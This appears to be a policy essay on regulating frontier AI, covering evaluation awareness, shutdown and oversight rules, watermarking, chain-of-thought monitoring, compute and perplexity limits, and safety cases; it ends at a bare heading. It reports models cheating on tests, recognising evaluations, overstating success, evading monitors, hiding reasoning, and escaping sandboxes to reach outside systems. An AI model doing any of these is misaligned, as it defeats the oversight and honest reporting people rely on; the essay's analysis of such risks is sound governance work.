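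Recognising a test matters for safety mainly if it changes what the model does. Anthropic looked for this in Claude Mythos 5.2 by examining the model's internal activity during an automated safety audit. In 43% of the audit records, it found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a specific choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes these figures from the model's system card, Anthropic's published report on its tests. The post reasonably criticises Anthropic for saying little about whether the influence made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

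Experiments on whether AI models behave differently when they know they are being tested have found effects in both directions. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), an informal study, used a task that tempted models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task was a test of behaviour. The previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The study took a couple of days and this comparison used a single task, so it is weak evidence about the size of the effect, but regulators should worry about this kind of change.

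Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite in research for OpenAI. They studied long tasks in which an AI agent runs into a warning or restriction and has to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, for better or worse depending on whether the explanation was correct. Models may therefore do badly in tests because they wrongly infer what the tester wants.

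Volkswagen's software always made the cars look cleaner than they were, so a regulator knew which way the laboratory figures were wrong. A regulator cannot assume that an AI model's test score is too favourable and correct it with a safety margin. Volkswagen's engineers also wrote their software to detect the test, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. That would make a ban on defeat devices hard to apply.

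Tests of ability can also mislead, because a model that gets hold of the answers or breaks the rules can look more capable than it is. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model recognised a public test of web research and got hold of the answers. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models checked by Britain's AI Security Institute took forbidden shortcuts in cybersecurity tests, in 7.8% to 14.1% of attempts.

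*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model because the model often mentioned that it was being tested, which made the safety test results unreliable.

### Better tests, and evidence from outside them

NHTSA dealt with the missing dummies by widening the range of dummies, and AI developers can similarly draw their tests from real use. OpenAI has tried this with about 1.3 million conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models. It removes identifying details, keeps the beginning of each conversation, and has a new model write the next reply. These conversations cover a broad range of uses and look less like tests. *Predicting LLM safety before release* reports that when the rate of an unwanted behaviour later changed by at least half, the method had correctly predicted the direction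 of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

The method works less well for new uses, since people may ask a more capable model to do things they never asked of the old one. It can also miss rare failures, for the same statistical reason that a fleet must drive hundreds of millions of miles to show a low death rate. Even if a certain failure never appeared in all 1.3 million conversations, this would show only that it happens less than about once in 430,000 conversations, and a popular chatbot handles far more than that in a day.

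Independent field testing of AI systems is the equivalent of the West Virginia researchers' road measurements of car emissions. Zhang, of the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents. About 2% included a severe case of the agent evading monitoring, and about 2% included a severe case of the agent overstating its success. The sessions came from a public collection and from Transluce's own work, so they may not represent coding in general. Emissions researchers could drive an ordinary car and measure its exhaust, but AI researchers need records of other people's work, which are often confidential and mostly held by AI developers.

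Developers can monitor those records themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of use inside the company caught the model working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. OpenAI paused internal use of one model after broadly similar incidents, then turned the failures into new tests. Models that did better on those tests also behaved more safely in real use. NHTSA had done much the same after its crash investigators found that people close to air bags were dying, when it wrote a test with dummies in that position. But monitoring only helps if the first failures are small enough to learn from.

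A tester with access to a model's internals can check whether the model is treating a test as real. Every model studied in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* had some internal distinction between tests and real use. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering such internal signals changed the model's behaviour. A tester could compare results with and without the alteration, and a large difference would be a reason to distrust the original score. The developers of most frontier models don't give outsiders this access, so a regulator would have to require it or rely on the developer's own analysis. Interpreting the signals is also much less certain than measuring exhaust gas.

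Another approach is to keep models from learning about the tests. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, proposes removing details of specific tests from the text used to train potentially dangerous models, but acknowledges that the case for this rests largely on intuition. Keeping tests secret would also prevent developers from certifying their own systems. Carmakers can certify their own cars because NHTSA publishes its tests. A regulator could publish the method and the pass mark but draw the tasks at random from a private collection.

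Penalties work best against deliberate concealment. A heavy fine gives a company a reason not to build a defeat device. But if the company would also be fined for discovering that its model behaves differently in tests, it would have a reason not to look. It makes more sense to punish the company for hiding such a finding, or for failing to make a reasonable search, than for reporting it.

These remedies do little about harm that takes years to appear. New Zealand would have lost far less if builders had tried the new walls on a few hundred houses and waited a decade. An AI developer can also release a model to a small group first, but companies replace their models every few months. By the time a slow harm appeared, the company would probably have withdrawn the model that caused it, and several later models might have the same fault.

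## Requiring specific mechanisms or technical limits in frontier AI

A regulator who can't trust the tests of an AI model, and can't wait to see what the model does in use, can require a particular safeguard or limit how powerful the model may become. Lawmakers and AI companies have proposed stop buttons, human reviewers, hidden labels on AI-made content and limits on training, and some of these are already law. Each one assumes something about how AI works, just as the brake standard assumed that a driver would work the brakes by foot.

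### The case for requiring a mechanism

Mechanisms are easier to check than behaviour. An inspector can check whether a company can shut down its model by ordering a shutdown and timing it. Measuring how often the model deceives people requires tests, and the results may be unreliable if the model detects that it is being tested.

A regulator can also require a mechanism without knowing how large the risk is. Nobody can say with confidence whether the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is one in ten or one in a million. An off switch that is cheap to build is worth having across most of that range. A rule that limited the risk itself would need a numerical limit and a way to measure the risk.

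The argument for requiring a specific mechanism is strongest for harm that must not happen even once. An outcome rule takes effect only after the harm, and a test can't rule out rare failures. A mechanism can work even when the software fails. Hardware interlocks would have done so in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that lacked them. Frontier AI has few controls that are as independent of the software. Cutting a model's electricity or network connection probably comes closest.

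### Shutdown

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy or derivative of the model under its control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that its focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, does not require a shutdown capability.

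SB 1047 would have worked best for a model that ran only in its developer's data centres. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone with enough hardware can run a copy that the developer can't control. The bill therefore covered only copies under the developer's control. This was fair to developers, but it left out the copies that would be hardest to stop.

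Someone also has to decide to use the switch. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from its isolated environment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost", and a company worried about losing ground to competitors may wait too long. SB 1047 would have made developers write down in advance the conditions for shutting a model down, but they would still have had to judge whether those conditions had arisen.

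Stopping a model can also be dangerous if a hospital or power grid depends on it. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider such disruption. The European Union's AI Act has a narrower shutdown rule, under which the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to halt it "in a safe state".

### Human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used for hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. The article does not cover frontier models as such, but it applies to a high-risk system that a company builds on one.

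Article 14 assumes that a person can follow what the system is doing and respond in time. This is plausible for software that ranks 20 job applicants. But if a system makes 10,000 decisions a day, one reviewer working eight hours has less than three seconds for each. The company could review only a sample, but then most decisions would take effect without review.

Article 14 is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Generally, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, together they will miss only 1%. If the second reviewer simply agrees with the first, they will still miss 10%, even though the file will contain the same two signatures.

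Article 14 also rests on the assumption that human intervention improves the result, but Google left the pedals out of its car because it feared that passengers would override good decisions. As AI systems become more reliable than their reviewers at particular tasks, more of the overrides will be mistakes. Reducing errors will then no longer be a reason to keep a person in charge of those tasks, though there may still be other good reasons, such as giving a rejected job applicant somebody to appeal to.

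### Marking AI output

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output so that software can detect that it is artificial. The marks must be effective and robust as far as technically feasible, but the provider chooses the method. California's AI Transparency Act is more prescriptive. It requires a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that gives the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. It doesn't cover text, which is much harder to mark.

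One way to mark text is to use a secret key to split the possible next words into two halves, then make the model slightly favour one half. Unmarked writing would use the favoured words about half the time. If a 200-word passage contains 140 favoured words, that is more than five standard deviations above the expected 100, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

A watermark in a model's word choices depends on the model having several suitable words to choose from. A list of dates or a short piece of code leaves little room for one. A user can also remove the watermark by having another model rewrite the passage. For pictures, taking a screenshot discards any label stored in the original file.

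Marking rules rely on whoever made the generator to cooperate. A forger can use an open model and delete the code that adds the mark. A mark is therefore fairly good evidence that content came from AI, but the lack of one is poor evidence that it didn't. NHTSA's optional cyan lamps have the same weakness. Marking should still help platforms label the output of large commercial generators, whose owners have a reason to obey the law.

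### Keeping written reasoning readable

Many frontier models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A person or another program can read these steps and sometimes find a plan to cheat. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, researchers from several AI companies and safety organisations called this a "new and fragile opportunity" (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues agree that reading the chain of thought has been effective for detecting misbehaviour, but warn that it might stop working if training methods, data or scale change.

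A design rule could protect readable reasoning in two ways. It could forbid developers to reward or penalise what a model writes in its chain of thought, because a model penalised for writing down a bad plan may learn to keep the plan but stop writing it down. It could also forbid architectures that let a model reason at length without writing. One such architecture, recurrent depth, runs data through the same layers several times. A network that looped ten times through 100 layers would perform 1,000 layers' worth of computation before it wrote anything a monitor could read.

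A rule that only required a model to show its reasoning would depend on the model having to write in order to think, which is becoming less true. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that OpenAI's Astra can do much more without any written reasoning than an earlier model could. It quotes the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that OpenAI's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing". Such a model could comply with the rule by writing plausible steps while doing the important reasoning without writing it down.

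A performance rule might work better than a design rule. Guan and colleagues propose a metric for how well a monitor can judge a model from its reasoning. One kind of test changes something in the model's situation and checks whether the reasoning reveals the effect on its behaviour. A regulator could set a minimum score and leave the architecture to the developer. The developer might have to give up a more capable design to reach that score, so it would be more willing to comply if its competitors had to meet the same minimum.

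### Compute thresholds

Other rules rely on a number that is supposed to indicate how capable a model is. The most common is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For most language models, this is roughly six times the number of parameters (adjustable weights) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. For example, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

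That is just below the threshold in the AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider can dispute this, and the European Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

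Both laws use compute to decide which developers are covered. A developer above the threshold has more duties but can still release the model. Vehicle rules include both coverage tests and limits on what can be sold. Under NHTSA's proposal, whether a car has manual controls would decide which brake provisions apply to it, while the 70-metre stopping distance decides whether the maker can lawfully sell it. A rough proxy is more acceptable for coverage, because including a harmless model mostly adds paperwork. If the same proxy decided which models could be released, a mistake would block a useful model or permit a dangerous one.

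California's figure already looks too high, even for coverage. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish attributed many recent gains to better algorithms and warned that a 10²⁶ threshold on its own could miss capable models. Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June, though it expects this to affect it more than most other developers.

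McCandlish's statement covers most, but not all, of the year's Claude models. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more. SB 53 still covers the developer of even one model above the threshold, but exempts its smaller models from the duties that apply to each frontier model.

Better algorithms are a greater problem for proposed international agreements that would monitor large computing clusters. If a new method cuts the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds, a model that used to take 3 × 10²⁶ operations takes only 10²⁶, and a project could train it on a cluster smaller than those inspectors monitor. backslashN raised the concern that this may soon be possible, or may be already. Compute still limits what a developer can build with a given method, but a fixed threshold permits more capable models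 each time the methods improve.

### Limiting perplexity

OpenAI has proposed a proxy that accounts for better algorithms. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it was not trained on. He suggested that they agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only after people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a specific milestone.

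Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave the ones that actually came next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64. Perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4, so on average the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, which is better because lower perplexity means better predictions. Researchers usually quote the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss, which is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

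OpenAI measured its models on its internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). The log-perplexities below are from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the other two columns are calculated from them.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
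| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| The model that began producing mathematical breakthroughs | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 2 | About 50% |

Small differences in the score can therefore accompany enormous differences in ability, but nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. NHTSA can work out what a longer stopping distance means for a pedestrian, whereas a regulator choosing between limits of 0.72 and 0.70 would have little idea what practical difference the choice would make.

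On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman adopted the measure in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where it should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, wrote that the plan amounted to "no limits". That is harsh for an opening proposal, but companies would have nothing to comply with unless the threshold had a number and someone to check it.

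### Anthropic's reply

Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but identified three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. One is that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the second stage of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In the second, reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as coding and gets rewards for success.

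The OpenAI models o1 and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o. On Anthropic's overall capability score, however, GPT-4o got 127, o1 142.5 and o3 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3 (凤凰网科技, 2026, *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应*).

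OpenAI's history suggests how much a limit on loss could miss. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress in that period, including its first reasoning models. The comparison is not exact, because OpenAI tested on a small amount of text and changed how it splits text into tokens. Starting with GPT-5.3, loss has fallen quickly, so a limit would have more effect now.

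The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that companies could manipulate the score. Unlike an ordinary safety test, this limit would give a company a reason to make its model look bad at predicting text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite, though it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler ones might look like ordinary engineering. For example, splitting text into fewer tokens raises the loss per token. A model with a total loss of 200 on a passage scores 0.80 if the passage is split into 250 tokens and 1.00 if it is split into 200. A regulator could fix this particular problem by measuring loss per character on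 a shared set of texts.

The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk than pretraining of models acting against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan recommends also tracking how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

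Anthropic and OpenAI both have a commercial interest in which measure the industry chooses, so it helps that outside researchers reached similar conclusions. Larsen and colleagues think existing models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They also worry about an "overhang", in which companies keep discovering better pretraining methods that the limit stops them from using. Capabilities could then jump if somebody stole those methods or the limit ended.

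Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, provided a reasonable third party enforces it. They argue that delay is useful even if progress later speeds up, and that companies could add limits on other parts of training once a basic standard existed. They also consider perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a good safety case. Their position seems right for a temporary limit with independent auditors, combined with Kaplan's other measures. A permanent limit on perplexity alone would probably restrict only one way of building models.

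### Banning precursor traits

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go further than any of these proposals. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and it would pause advanced AI development. It has not become law.

If superintelligence is as dangerous as the bill's supporters think, a regulator can't wait until somebody has built it and then test it. Banning systems with precursor traits would leave a margin for error. But those traits have to distinguish dangerous systems from useful ones. A law that listed the ability to write working software, for instance, would cover most chatbots now on sale. Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects to the bill on these grounds.

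In November, Casar said a priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Such a ban would target a specific danger, but it would be hard to define what it covers. An AI that fixes a bug in training code helps to build a better model, and so does one that designs the next model without human involvement. Kaplan's measure of how much AI speeds up AI research could place both on one scale, but Congress would still have to choose the point at which AI's help becomes illegal.

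### Stale rules, formal compliance and safer designs

Design rules go out of date, as their critics say, but some do so much faster than others. A shutdown requirement refers to computers and network connections, which every model needs, so it could still apply after a complete change in how developers build AI. A rule about models' written reasoning depends on a technique that became common only in late 2024, and it may be out of date before a legislature can pass it.

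Even if a rule does not become outdated, companies can comply with it in form only. A company can install a stop button that no employee has the authority to press, or hire reviewers who approve everything. A regulator could counter this with drills, such as ordering a shutdown without warning and timing how long the last copy of the system takes to stop, or adding known errors to a reviewer's queue and counting how many are caught. Neither drill would require an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. The rule would then combine a required mechanism with a required result, as the brake standard does.

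The concern about blocking safer designs is most serious for rules that require readable reasoning. A ban on unwritten reasoning would exclude a model that reasons without words, even if its internal workings were easier to check than any written explanation. No developer appears to have built a frontier model like that, so the ban would probably sacrifice little safety for now. It is harder to imagine a shutdown requirement excluding a safer system. But a shutdown switch creates a new danger, because an attacker who gained control of it could turn off a service that hospitals rely on.

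## Requiring results or sound management from frontier AI developers

Lawmakers could limit the harm that AI developers may cause and let the companies choose the safeguards. An outcome rule might require, for example, that each developer's models have no more than a one in 10,000 chance per year of causing a disaster that kills 1,000 people. A new architecture or training method would not make such a rule out of date, and lawmakers would decide how much risk to accept. But nobody can currently check whether a developer complies. Current laws therefore mostly regulate how developers manage risk and let the developers decide how much risk is acceptable.

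### A ceiling on the chance of catastrophe

A regulator can't check whether a developer is below the ceiling by waiting to see if a disaster happens. Under the same calculation used for robotaxi mileage, a developer would need 30,000 years without a disaster to show with 95% confidence that it was below the ceiling. Ten developers with equally safe models would still need 3,000 years if they combined their records, and they replace their models every few months.

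Serious reactor accidents are also too rare to count, but nuclear regulators can estimate their probability. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Engineers list the sequences of failures that could damage the core, then combine the failure rates of the pumps, valves and power supplies involved, which they know from long experience.

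An AI developer could try the same with its own safeguards. Suppose it relies on training that makes the model well behaved, a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and a monitor, and each fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, all three happen together one time in a million, a figure about as reassuring as one in the safety study for the Therac-25. But a model that can escape the sandbox may also be able to fool the monitor. If the other two safeguards fail in a tenth of the cases where the first one does, all three fail together one time in 1,000. Nobody has the data to choose between these figures, and a developer would naturally prefer the lower one.

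Lawmakers would also have to divide the allowed risk among developers. Ten developers that each just met the limit would together create a risk of about one in 1,000 per year, and an eleventh would add to it without breaking any rule.

An outcome rule doesn't need a numerical limit if a court can judge the company's conduct instead. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The state could have sued a developer whose carelessness caused such harm. New York's legislature went further in June 2025 and voted to ban the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law leaves out the ban.

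A performance rule for AI is easier to write if it covers only what a model says. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a 2024 Chinese draft standard for licensing AI models, which requires them to answer a set percentage of questions from a standard bank "correctly". No regulator has a comparable question bank to test whether a model would sabotage its developer, and a model that recognised the questions as a test might give misleading answers.

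### SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have trained a model above the law's compute threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires the framework to describe how the developer approaches ten matters, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, when it uses outside assessors, how it secures unreleased models and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The law does not set the capability thresholds or specify which safeguards are good enough.

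SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law requires developers to assess this risk, publish a summary of the assessment with each new model and avoid materially false statements about the risk, but it sets no limit on the risk itself. Developers must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of the risks from internal use of their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.

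Some requirements became weaker before the bill passed. An earlier version would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to a committee analysis by the California State Assembly. The final law requires developers only to describe their approach to outside assessment. The maximum penalty also fell from $10 million to $1 million, according to a later analysis from the California Legislature. That is very little for a company with billions in revenue, so the law probably relies more on embarrassment than on fines. The Governor of California (2025) announced that the California Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law every year.

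New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and the legislature agreed to amend it. The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, bring it close to SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that they also give the state's Department of Financial Services power to write rules and enforce the law. This may be the most important difference from California's law, because the department could make the duties more specific without new legislation.

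The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Providers can show compliance by signing a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026.

The code is more detailed than the American laws. It requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Before releasing a model, the company has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, using criteria it wrote itself. The code also sets a design rule for security by listing particular measures, but it lets a company substitute others that achieve the same objectives.

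| Duty | Where it applies | Kind of rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write a risk framework and follow it | All three | Management |
| Assess the most serious risks before release | All three | Management; the company sets the pass mark |
| Include listed information in a report on each new model | All three | Design, but for a document |
| Report serious incidents by a deadline | California, usually 15 days; New York, 72 hours; EU code, 2 to 15 days | Management |
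| Adopt listed security measures or equivalents | EU code | Design, with equivalence |
| Reach a stated score in a stated safety test | None | Performance |
| Keep the probability or amount of harm below a limit | None | Outcome |

A company can comply with several of these laws using much the same paperwork. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both the catastrophic risks in SB 53 and the systemic risks in the AI Act.

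A developer can adopt a poor framework. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers graded developers' safety practices and failed three companies: xAI (US), DeepSeek (China) and Mistral (France). Mistral came last, although the institute considers the EU a leader in AI safety regulation. The index appeared shortly before the Commission could enforce the Act's duties on these models, so it is too early to conclude that the European rules have failed. The grades do show how much safety practices can differ when each company decides for itself what good practice is.

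### Capability thresholds

The thresholds these laws refer to began as voluntary commitments. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has promised to add safeguards or stop. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the associated risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also requires such safeguards during development.

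A model's abilities are easier to test than the probability of a disaster. Nobody can measure the chance that somebody will use a model to shut down a power grid, but a tester can check whether the model can break into a practice network. The ability thresholds that the model reaches then determine which safeguards the company needs. A company can also set these thresholds before it builds the model, when less money depends on where they are set.

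The second half of the promise is much less precise, because "sufficiently" leaves about as much room for judgement as "adequate" does in the New Zealand building code's requirement for resistance to moisture. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them.

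In 2026, Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI had said two weeks earlier that it was rewriting its safety rules. The changes included tighter limits on models' network access and permissions, so they may well have made the rules stricter. But a company that can rewrite its own rules just as a model reaches the top threshold could also use that power to loosen them.

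### Safety cases and OpenAI's practice

Once a model has crossed a threshold, someone has to judge whether its safeguards are enough. A safety case sets out the argument that they are, so that other people can challenge it. It starts with a main claim, for example that a training run will not harm anyone outside the company. The developer divides this into smaller claims, such as that the model will seldom try to do harm, that it can't reach the internet if it does try, and that a monitor will catch it in time if it gets out. Each smaller claim needs evidence, and a reviewer can see which ones the main claim depends on.

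OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

Under OpenAI's guidelines, someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the training run, as 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. These checks are sensible, but everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, which wants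 the model.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, applies the same thinking to a model's whole life. The account is partly a response to an incident in July, when OpenAI models got out of an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages, with a safety review before each move to the next:

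- During research, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust training to make a model safe.
- When employees start using the model in their work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and source code. OpenAI then relies more on the model's own behaviour, on monitoring, and on classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests.
- After public release, it adds investigations of misuse across many accounts. Outside groups test the most capable models before they get this far.

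日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) also describes a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The system acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher hasn't written a stop function. If the system breaks down, the models stop too.

A regulator could put a figure like thirty-five seconds in a performance rule, but it covers only the time after somebody gives the order to stop. On 20 September, an AI agent in training exploited a badly configured address lookup service to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job two and a half hours after that. A rule that timed only how quickly the job stopped after the order would not have covered most of this delay.

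The September incident also tested OpenAI's layered approach. The isolation failed but the monitor worked, so the damage seems to have been small. Any claim in a safety case that the model could not reach the internet would still have been wrong. OpenAI's guidelines call for a plan to pause every affected run when a new flaw might invalidate a safety case. OpenAI did pause its most capable models for 11 days, although nothing in SB 53 specifically required it to.

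### Broad principles or exact rules

In *From Principles to Rules*, Jonas Schuett and co-authors recommend that the law start with principles and move towards rules as knowledge improves. A principle might require AI systems to be safe and secure, while a rule might require a developer to run a particular test in a particular way. Rules are easier and cheaper to enforce and give companies more certainty, but they go out of date sooner and can encourage box-ticking. Schuett and co-authors base their recommendation on the assumptions that people understand the risks poorly, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are in the best position to improve them.

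They also advise regulators to closely oversee how developers follow the principles, and governments to urgently hire people who can do this. These parts of the advice are easier for a legislature to forget, and California has adopted the broad duties without much of the oversight. The move to rules may also never happen, as the FDA's unfinished performance standards for medical devices suggest.

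Cary Coglianese, a critic of performance rules, prefers management rules for AI. In *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and Colton Crum argue that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for fixed barriers. They compare management rules to a dog's leash, which lets the dog explore but protects other people only if somebody keeps hold of the handle. The comparison is a good one, but the length of the leash also matters, and SB 53 lets developers decide how much freedom to allow themselves.

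### Regulating the developer

If the law regulates management, it makes sense to decide coverage by looking at the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose covering developers that spend more than a certain amount per year on AI research or computing. They argue that the features of a powerful model keep changing, so a legal definition based on those features soon covers the wrong models. OpenAI's small o1-mini, for instance, could beat many frontier models at coding but almost certainly fell outside SB 1047's definition.

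Ball and Ramakrishnan also want the duties to cover a developer's activities as a whole. A company may need to guard against an employee who sabotages its safety systems, or against the theft of a new training method, and neither risk is tied to any one model. The Hugging Face incident supports their view. Its main cause was an internal research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so a rule that took effect only on release would not have covered that model.

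The drawback is that a small company might build or copy a dangerous model cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms at the frontier, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The problem is therefore tolerable for now, but it would grow if better algorithms made frontier models much cheaper. SB 53 partly avoids it by combining the two approaches. Any company that trains a large enough model has to publish basic information about it, and those with high revenue have to do much more.

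### Companies that write their own standard

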